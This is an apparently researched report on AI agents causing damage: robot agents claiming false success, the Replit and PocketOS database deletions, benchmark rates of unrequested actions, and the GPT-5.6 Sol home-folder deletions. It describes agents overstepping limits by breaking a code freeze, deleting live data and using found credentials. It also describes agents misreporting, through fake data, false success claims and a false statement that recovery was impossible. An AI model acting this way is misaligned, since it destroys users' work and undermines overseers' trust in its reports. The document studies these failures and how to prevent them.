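In one task, a robot must put cubes in a box that is covered by a transparent lid. Opus 5.5 lowered a cube, noticed that the gripper had stopped early, assumed that the cube had reached the bottom and let go. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", but they were on the lid. On this task and a similar one, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Words to World*, saw the same behavior in a simulated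 building task. Two bricks had drifted about 21 millimeters, but GPT-6 treated this as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. In these cases, the model received evidence of the problem but kept its false belief because it reasoned incorrectly about that evidence.

When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every goal, its success rate rose from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when they told it the hidden cause. They also wrote longer instructions that ask for small, reversible tests, repeated checks of finished steps and a real change of approach after a failure. With GPT-6.1 Sol, these instructions raised success within three attempts from 75% to 90%. First-attempt success, which matters for accidents because a real robot may not get a second attempt, rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, or six more successes in 120 cases.

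The share of failures caused by missing information varies between tests. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) hid what the robot needed in drawers, under mugs or in the dark, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 23.8% of episodes. For the three models whose failures they analyzed, 38 to 41% of failures occurred because the agent never obtained the evidence it needed. Often it had seen the closed drawer or cabinet several times without opening it. In *RoboARCade*, by contrast, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that misunderstanding the scene ended only 2 to 6% of attempted subtasks, while poor strategy and imprecise movement caused most failures. Their tasks depended more on precise handling and long sequences of steps, which probably explains much of the difference.

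Two other simulation studies suggest caution about results from a single setup like Mobipick's. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a household robot run by the model Gemma made no prohibited interventions in the main test home but made them in 15 episodes across ten other homes, including switching off the stove while a resident was cooking. In *Alpha* (2026), an agent and an error-free scripted controller failed in exactly the same episodes when the robot's grip slipped or the target was physically out of reach. Without such a comparison, researchers could easily blame the language model for a hardware problem.

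There is still little evidence from physical robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports 33 trials of GPT-6 Astra on 12 tasks, with one full success, before a safety stop left the official test unfinished. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions that real-robot tests of a frontier model were halted after unsafe actions damaged hardware, probably referring to the same test. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 Astra rubbed a memory module, a computer part, with a wet tissue. The researchers ran the task only once, so the result does not show how often this mistake happens. But the module was clearly visible in the wrist camera beforehand, so a better camera would not have prevented the mistake.

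## Databases deleted while the agent was doing something else: Replit and PocketOS

In most of the deletions described so far, moving or deleting something was part of the job, and the agent got the target or the method wrong. In two well-known cases, nobody had asked for a deletion. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. In April 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a login problem and deleted the disk that held the company's live data. Each agent apparently met something unexpected and added a destructive step of its own, which is a planning error. Both were probably also wrong about which data that step would affect.

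### Replit and the code freeze

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an agent, which writes the code and can put the finished app online. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, started using it in July 2025. On July 17 he called it the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). A day later he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then he lost the database:

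1. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".
2. The agent ran database commands anyway and deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.
3. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, did not work for databases. It added that it had destroyed every version of the data.
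4. On July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all.
5. On July 20 he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit. By his account, the agent broke that day's freeze seconds later.

The freeze was only a written instruction to the model, and Replit's software did not block changes while it was in force. Accounts differ on how often Lemkin repeated the instruction. SaaStr's *Replits New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quotes Lemkin using the same number about a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

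Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real users, so the agent could reach live data during development. SaaStr partly accepts the blame for this, writing that its team never thought the test and live databases would be the same.

It is less clear why the agent ran the commands. SaaStr writes that it "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* traces this to screenshots of the agent's own messages, according to which it saw an empty database and assumed that pushing its changes would be safe. If the agent believed that, the plan makes some sense, since overwriting an empty test database destroys no data. But a database with records of more than a thousand executives should not look empty, and the agent should have stopped to find out why it did. Neither source explains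 the empty result, and the only evidence for it seems to be the agent's messages.

The false statement about recovery is much better documented, because Lemkin tested it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's quick-start guide as saying that a rollback also reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent answered confidently without access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and its answer nearly prevented the recovery. Analytics India Magazine repeated the agent's claim as fact, reporting that the deletion was irreversible.

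Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on July 20 that an agent in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. NDTV quotes him promising Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. It also promised one-click restoration, gave the agent access to the internal documentation, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr expected the separate databases to prevent another such deletion but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Palmer (2025) announced in October that Replit would keep deleted databases for seven days, during which support staff could restore them.

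### PocketOS and the nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

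1. The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, a long password that lets programs give orders to Railway, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
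4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The live database was on it, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The request contained the token and the instruction `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. The instruction didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or to the live system. Railway checked that the token was valid, then deleted the volume.

In its later message to Crane, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The message does not make clear whether they shared it or the agent had picked the production system's volume. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, calls it a production volume. Either way, looking up the volume before deleting it would probably have revealed the mistake.

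Later retellings changed some of these details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. But Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token was for Railway and that Railway hosted the data, and both printed the same command, which is addressed to Railway. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but Cursor is another company's product.

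Crane at first believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies, which were Crane's customers, had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

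Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. On Sunday Crane wrote that the data was back, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team had restored it 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. PocketOS lost about two days of normal operation and a lot of work, but no data. As with Grigorev's database at AWS, the data was restored from a copy that neither the customer nor the agent could see.

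### What an agent's apology is worth

Both agents wrote long apologies. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. Crane called the Cursor agent's message a confession and put it in his headline. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

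That caution is warranted because an agent's apology, like Gemini's remark that `mkdir` had probably failed silently, is text that the model generates afterwards from the log and the user's question. The model has no record of the computation that produced the delete command, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time. A different model given the same log and question would probably write a similar apology, even though it had deleted nothing.

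The wording of Lemkin's question also matters. When he asked for an explanation, he had already stated that the agent deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed. People often write that they panicked when they apologize for a disaster, so the agent was likely to use that word whether or not anything like panic occurred.

Some of the agents' statements can be compared with other evidence:

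| Agent | Statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | It destroyed all versions of the database | False, since the rollback worked |
| Replit | It destroyed months of work | Doubtful, since Lemkin had been building with Replit for about nine days |
| Replit | It panicked | None |
| Cursor | Nobody asked it to delete anything | Crane and Abdelwahab both confirm this |
| Cursor | It did not check the volume first | A full log would settle this, but Crane's post gives only the final command |
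| Cursor | It guessed that only staging would be affected | The task was in staging, which fits, but nothing confirms the guess |
| Cursor | It violated every principle it was given | Unclear. It quoted a rule against guessing, which it broke if it did guess, and a rule against destructive `git` commands, which doesn't literally cover deleting a volume |

The "months of work" could include data that Lemkin had collected earlier. Still, this statement and the false one about the database versions both make Replit's agent look guiltier than the evidence does. Agents may tend to over-confess when an angry user confronts them, though two statements from one agent are too few to establish that. An agent's confession can be wrong even when it is unflattering, so it doesn't deserve the extra trust that people often give to statements against the speaker's interest.

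The messages are still useful as leads. If the agent wrote that it never checked the volume, an investigator can search the log for a command that did so. Reasoning that the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than an apology, because it was in the prompt when the model generated the deletion command and could have influenced that command.

Stronger evidence still would come from restoring the situation just before the deletion in a sandbox and running the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. For example, if the agent kept deleting the volume when it was clearly named "production", the explanation about staging would look wrong. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such a test. The claim that the Cursor agent guessed is therefore plausible but unproven, while the command, the token and the deletion are well established.

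### The dispute over cause

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions and used an old route into Railway's system. Abdelwahab's milder account implies that the incident began with the model's choice. He writes that the agent was working from an interpretation of its task, that such interpretations can drift, and that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production.

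Crane directed most of his anger at Cursor and Railway. He had paid for what he considered the best model and had written explicit safety rules into his project. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. He concluded that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems receiving the agent's commands have to enforce such rules. He postponed the question of how much responsibility the model bears.

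Crane and Railway disagree most directly about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, and that he had no warning that a token for managing web addresses could delete disks. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He conceded that Railway's setup page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

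Both have a point. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion if the volume belonged only to the live system. But the project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, and apparently not what it can do there. PocketOS needed to manage web addresses on its live system, and a project token for that purpose might still have allowed the live volume to be deleted.

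Crane also complained that Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting data. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which a user could undo them, but requests sent by programs took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated programs had always relied on Railway carrying out valid requests. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, whereas Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. With the delay, nobody has to approve a deletion beforehand, but somebody has to notice it in time to undo it. Crane noticed within minutes, so the delay would have let him recover his data.

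Some critics blame the users, and they are partly right. The Stack raised the possibility that Lemkin had trusted a model's output without question and had not read the manual. That criticism is fair about the recovery, since the guide described the rollback, but less convincing about the deletion, because Replit had connected its agent to the shared database by default. Crane left a powerful token where the agent could read it, but he had not given it to the agent for this task and says he did not know what the token could do.

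*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog that includes the Replit case, argues that agent failures are failures of whole systems, in which a model's behavior combines with credentials and access. This explanation fits both incidents better than blaming any single cause. The model chose to send a delete command, the shared database and the broad token let the command reach live data, and the missing delay meant PocketOS could not simply undo it. Changing any of these would have prevented the damage or made it much smaller.

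Each side also has a reason to stress the others' mistakes. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, and Railway was promoting its services to people who use agents. The facts they agree on are therefore the most reliable.

### Unrequested steps in a controlled test

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take steps that nobody requested, which two incidents cannot show. It used about 7,400 routine programming tasks built from 115 real software projects, with no attacker involved. In some tasks, the agent has to write a missing function. In others, it has to delete a file, find and remove a file that doesn't belong, or move a function to another file. In a third group, it only has to run or test a function, so it has little reason to change the project.

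The researchers tested three agent programs, OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each run, software compared the project's files with the originals to find unrequested changes. Another model judged four of the eleven measures from the log. On a sample of 200 runs, it agreed with human reviewers 96.5% of the time about whether the agent had read the right files, but only 72% of the time about whether the agent had done the task.

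The table gives the percentage of runs with each problem for three of the ten combinations:

| Problem | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands, GPT-5 | OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running or testing a function** | | | |
| Read too few or too many files | 73.5 | 61.5 | 97.5 |
| Created an unrequested file | 79.0 | 21.0 | 14.5 |
| Changed an unrelated file | 8.5 | 13.0 | 30.0 |
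| Changed the computer's setup needlessly | 28.0 | 16.5 | 53.0 |
| Deleted a file without being asked | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Did not do the task | 0.5 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| **Moving or deleting files and functions** | | | |
| Deleted a file without being asked | 12.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

The reading figures are hard to interpret because the measure counts both reading too little and reading more than necessary. The maximum that Do and colleagues highlight, 98.5%, came from Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also failed to do the task in 97.5% of the same runs. However, they also inspected logs by hand and report that agents often acted before reading. For example, some agents asked to remove the file that didn't belong never checked which files the rest of the project used, and deleted the wrong one.

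The other problems vary widely in seriousness. A leftover test script is only clutter, but agents also made needless changes to the setup, such as installing packages and running `git checkout`, which can discard uncommitted edits. When agents wrote missing functions, GPT-5 in OpenHands altered text that it should have preserved in 59.3% of runs. For those tasks the researchers compared only the function's written description, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 damaged working code.

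The tests most relevant to the Replit and PocketOS deletions are those in which the agent was asked to run or test something. In these, the ten combinations deleted a file without being asked in 0 to 3.5% of runs, compared with 3.5 to 24% when the task already involved moving or deleting. Agents routinely did more than their users asked, but they rarely deleted anything unless the task already involved rearranging files. Even a rate of 1% would matter to a company that runs agents thousands of times. However, the tests included no live databases or stray tokens, and all four models are at least a generation old, so the rates can't be applied directly to incidents like Crane's.

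Do and colleagues also tested whether written rules help, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files before editing, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the rules added, the average problem rate across all eleven measures rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Unrequested deletions became rarer in OpenHands but more common in smolagents. A different set of rules might work better, but the result fits what Lemkin and Crane found when they relied on written instructions.

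Changing the tools worked better. In the CODE-KIT method, a second model reads the task and gives the agent only the rules and special tools it needs, such as one that can edit a single function without touching the rest of the file. This lowered the average rate to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands improved less, partly because agents could still use its general file editor and command line instead of the special tools. Similarly, Railway's dashboard would have delayed the PocketOS deletion by 48 hours, but the agent sent its request from the command line.

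## The GPT-5.6 file deletions and OpenAI's training against destructive actions

Written rules did little to stop unrequested steps in the tests by Do and colleagues. A company that develops its own model can also train it to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI has trained the models behind Codex this way since at least November 2025. By April 2026, their scores on OpenAI's test for avoiding such actions had risen from 0.66 to 0.90. In July, within days of GPT-5.6's release, users reported that it had wiped their home folders and, in one case, a live database.

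### Training with a simulated user

A coding agent often works in the same files as the person who gave it the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task.

Suppose Anna asks an agent to add a search box to a shop's website. While it works, she corrects a price in a file that the agent has also changed. The agent rereads the file, finds a line it didn't write and mistakes it for an error. It runs `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to the last version saved in Git. The agent can write the search box again, but Anna's correction is lost because she hadn't saved it in Git. OpenAI lists this command among the dangerous operations that a simple-sounding instruction such as "reset the branch"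 can involve. Another is `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The Codex model starts a programming task.
2. A second model plays the user and makes edits that conflict with the Codex model's work.
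3. The Codex model carries on with the task, and either keeps the edits or undoes them.
4. If it has not undone the user's edits by the end, it receives a reward.
5. Training adjusts the model so that it behaves more often as it did in the rewarded attempts.

This training should teach a model that changes it doesn't recognize may be someone else's work. It teaches much less about other ways to lose data, such as running a delete command on the wrong folder, because the reward depends on what happens to the simulated user's edits.

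OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and reports that OpenAI also extended the prompt in Codex's command-line version so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

### The destructive-action scores

OpenAI built a test to check whether the training worked. The first column of the table below shows the scores (higher is better), taken from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The other two columns come from a harder test, which appears only in the GPT-5.5 card. In that test, the agent has already worked on a project for a long time and has to undo its own changes without touching those of a simulated user.

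| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI does not give the number of tasks or explain exactly how it computes the scores. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5-Codex did something destructive in about one run in three, and GPT-5.5 did so in one in ten.

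It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the training. OpenAI apparently introduced the simulated user with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 0.05 higher than the previous model, but that model had already scored 0.04 higher than its own predecessor. The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also changed the prompt.

GPT-5.3-Codex's scores are also the clearest sign that results on one of these tests are a poor guide to results on the other. It usually left the user's edits alone while writing code, scoring 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, but it scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work while undoing its own.

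With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed its approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, the company had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to protect users' data. For GPT-5.6 it dropped the extra prompting and relied on training, because it wanted the models to work more independently. The release consisted of the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna:

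| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 has 0.88 here instead of 0.90 because OpenAI takes comparison values from recent versions of its older models, and these can vary slightly.

The last column matters because an agent could avoid every overwrite by doing nothing. If the scores are again treated as shares of runs, Sol protected the data and did the task in 44% of runs, protected the data but failed the task in 39%, and overwrote something in 17%. OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. The difference between the scores is small, but Sol overwrote something about 40% more often, in 17% of runs instead of 12%. Without the number of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the difference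 is due to chance.

### The home-folder deletions of July 2026

The command line keeps named values, called environment variables, for the programs it runs. One of them, `HOME`, holds the location of the user's home folder, where people keep their documents, settings and usually their projects. When a command contains `$HOME`, the command line replaces it with that location before running the command. For a Mac user called anna, `ls $HOME` becomes `ls /Users/anna`.

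Programmers sometimes point `HOME` at a temporary folder, for example so that a program they are testing can't change their real settings. Afterwards they delete the temporary folder:

1. `export HOME=/tmp/test` gives the variable a new value.
2. The test runs and leaves its files in `/tmp/test`.
3. `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes `/tmp/test`.

This is safe within a single command-line session, but the new value disappears when the session ends. If the agent's scaffolding starts a new session for every command, `HOME` has its old value again by step 3, and the deletion becomes `rm -rf /Users/anna`. The one-line version, `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"`, also deletes `/Users/anna`, because the command line fills in the old value of `$HOME` before it applies the new one.

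The delete command looks the same whether it is harmless or disastrous. Running `echo "$HOME"` first would show which folder the command is about to delete. Using a new variable, such as `TEST_DIR`, and leaving `HOME` alone would be safer still. In a fresh session `TEST_DIR` would be empty, so `rm -rf "$TEST_DIR"` would delete nothing.

Matt Shumer, an AI investor and the head of OthersideAI, reported the best-known case on July 10, the day after the release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Sol on a cleanup task in Codex's Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy. A *sub-agent*, a second agent launched by the main one to review the work, reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. By the time Shumer stopped it, it had deleted almost all the files in his home folder. The command contained the folder's full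 path, so a safeguard that only looked for `$HOME` in delete commands would have missed it.

Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his "entire production database". It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he had been using Full Access mode and that no other model had ever done this to him. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that Sol had decided, without being asked, to run "destructive integration tests". An integration test checks whether the parts of a program work together, and a destructive one may empty a database to start from a known state. This is harmless on a test database. If Sol took the live database for a disposable one, it made the same mistake as the agent that gave Prisma the wrong address.

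eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that an agent used by Joey Kudish, also a developer, completed its task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. The agent passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered the files from backups and asked OpenAI to tone Sol down.

The only evidence for this is what the users posted, but Shumer and Kudish independently described a cleanup in which a sub-agent deleted the wrong folder. Handing a deletion to a sub-agent may well add to the risk, because a sub-agent usually starts with a short prompt from the main agent and can lack the earlier steps it could have used to work out that the path was wrong.

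### OpenAI's explanation and the August fixes

On July 16 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published a statement about the deletions. Willison quotes the main part. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened under these conditions:

- The user had turned on full access, and Codex was running without its sandbox and without auto-review.
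- The model tried to redefine `HOME` in order to set up a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". Auto-review is an automated check on risky actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it handles approval requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as a request to run a command outside the sandbox, but does not check commands that the current settings already allow. It therefore checks nothing when a user gives an agent full access and requires no approvals.

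The explanation fits Shumer's case well. It may fit Kudish's, depending on how the wrong path arose, but it doesn't account for the cleanup nobody had requested. It does not fit Lemos's case, because redefining `HOME` would not lead an agent to run destructive tests on a live database. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes Sottiaux's "most commonly" to "almost always", which makes the explanation sound more complete than it is.

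Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the rest of the statement. Sottiaux conceded that OpenAI did not want this behavior even from a model with full access, and said it happened "extremely rarely", without giving a rate. He promised a detailed post-mortem within days and said OpenAI would change the developer message (the standing instructions in the prompt), steer users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards to the program around the model.

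According to Daily News' summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI eventually told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automated checks on risky delete commands and added reinforcement learning against destructive behavior. Another news summary, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (August 20, 2026), reports that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion before carrying it out.

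The rule about variables addresses the exact mistake Sottiaux described, if the model follows it, but would not stop an agent that has the wrong path. Checking the deletion target covers more cases. Software can easily recognize a user's home folder and refuse to delete it, but it is harder to detect that a folder called `old_results` contains the only copy of somebody's thesis.

Before these fixes were reported, a written safeguard caused another deletion. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, reconstructs it from a bug report. On August 4, a Windows user asked Codex to examine the records of earlier sessions. Codex wrote its command incorrectly, and Bash, the command line it was using, ran one of the records as a program. Each record began with the model's standing instructions, which included examples of commands the model must never run. The examples were in backticks, which programmers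 use to set off code, but Bash runs text between backticks as a command. One example, `rm -rf $HOME`, deleted the user's home folder.

In this case the model confused a file to read with a file to run, and the deletion command came from OpenAI's own text, so the model never decided to delete anything. Codex had also written its own command so that it discarded error messages, which might have revealed the mistake earlier. Vaughan suggests describing forbidden commands in ordinary words, so that no program can execute them by accident.

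### What OpenAI had reported before the release

The AI Incident Database's entry on Shumer includes an article titled "The Warning Was in the Manual". The GPT-5.6 card did contain a warning, and the most relevant part was a simulation of how the model would behave inside OpenAI, where staff use it to write code.

OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue each one from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the agents could not damage a real system. A monitor then graded each continuation for misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval and switching off monitoring systems. Grade 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had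 not observed any by Sol.

Sol showed grade 3 behavior more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored how its staff used Sol in practice. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and noted that prompts urging the model to keep going could make the problem worse. It stressed that the absolute rates were low, but recommended that users supervise the agent, particularly during long tasks.

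The GPT-5.5 card reported that 0.01% of continuations were grade 3 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two cards' grades are not directly comparable, and Sol's rate was higher than GPT-5.5's. But even at 0.01%, a million such continuations would include about 100 that users strongly object to, so a low rate can still produce a stream of angry posts in the first week.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

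OpenAI also summarized real cases from its own offices. In one, a user had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on somebody else's hardware), labeled 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. Sol looked in one namespace (a named section of the system), could not find them, and began the cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down active programs and forcibly removed working copies of projects. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

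The three names were missing from that section, so the search had given Sol correct information. Sol should have looked elsewhere or asked, and choosing new targets instead was a planning error. It fits OpenAI's general description of the problem, which is that Sol assumes an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. In another case, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. The PocketOS agent had done something similar three months earlier.

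OpenAI treated Sol's substitution of machines as misaligned behavior and the home-folder deletions as honest mistakes. The cases differ because Sol acted on other machines even though its prompt named the authorized ones, whereas by Sottiaux's account it did not realize which folder it was deleting. The distinction matters less to the person who loses work, but it affects measurement, because OpenAI's monitor detects misalignment from the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning before a deletion mentions only a temporary folder, the monitor might not flag it, and the rates of misaligned behavior would leave out some of the accidents.

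### Whether the test measured the right error

The drop in Sol's avoidance score from 0.88 to 0.83 is weak evidence that there was a second warning before the July deletions. The test puts a user's changes into the files an agent is working on, then checks whether the agent overwrites them. No conflicting edit is on record in Shumer's case. The agent was removing what it took to be temporary files, but it had the wrong folder. An agent that never overwrites a user's changes could still make that mistake.

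The test might incidentally detect the deletion of a home folder that contained the user's changes, but only if the deletion happened during the test. If Sol wiped a home folder once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. The score mostly reflects a much more common error, which Sol made in perhaps one run in six under conditions that OpenAI designed to provoke it.

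Some earlier models that scored better than Sol also deleted large amounts of data, which is another reason for doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88, was supposed to clear out temporary Python folders for a Reddit user but erased the whole drive. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* attributes this to a misplaced backslash in the model's script. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that GPT-5.4, which scored 0.86, wiped about 240 gigabytes from a Downloads folder, along with other files, after he asked it to move some source code to another drive. Both models again deleted the wrong targets, and neither report involves a conflict over edits.

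The simulation was a better guide. It covered unrequested actions of all kinds, and the case of the virtual machines closely resembles a cleanup that spreads to the wrong place. It also showed a trend that did not appear in the overwrite test. The avoidance score rose from 0.86 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.90 for GPT-5.5 as the models got better at respecting a user's edits, but according to the GPT-5.5 card, the newer model was slightly more prone to misaligned behavior, nearly all of it minor. It more often went beyond users' requests, for example by treating existing work as its own or taking action when the user had only asked a question.

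It is unclear whether dropping the old prompts contributed to the deletions. The deletions began as soon as OpenAI released a model without those prompts, and within a week Sottiaux promised to update the developer message. But the only part of the old prompting that OpenAI describes told the model to discuss conflicting edits with the user, which would be unlikely to stop an agent from deleting a folder it believes to be its own. OpenAI could find out by running Sol with and without the old prompts on tasks that involve temporary folders, but its card includes no such comparison.

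### The model or the missing sandbox

Vaughan blames the way people were running the agent. He argues that in every deletion reported in July, the user had turned on full access, without Codex's sandbox or approval requests. The default settings described in OpenAI's cards support his argument, because they let an agent change files only in its current project and give it no network access. With these settings, the operating system should have refused to delete Shumer's home folder, and Sol could not have reached a database on another server.

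Vaughan believes that the August deletion bypassed the sandbox because Bash ran the session record directly. More likely, the session had no effective sandbox, since a sandbox of the kind OpenAI describes limits whatever a command does, including any file it runs by mistake. If so, his argument about July also applies to August.

However, a sandbox limits the damage from an error but doesn't change how often the model makes one. The best evidence against the model is OpenAI's own simulation, where GPT-5.5 and Sol continued the same sessions from the same points, so different permissions can't explain why Sol took more unwanted actions. People who gave Sol the same access as GPT-5.5 were taking a bigger risk, and most of them probably didn't know it.

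Sol is not the only model that makes this type of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar loss, in which two uses of a variable conflicted while Claude Opus 4.8 was working. The earlier Codex deletions also suggest that the problem is not unique to Sol. Sol is more likely to have made a known kind of error more often than to have introduced a new one, but there are far too few public reports to measure a difference in frequency.

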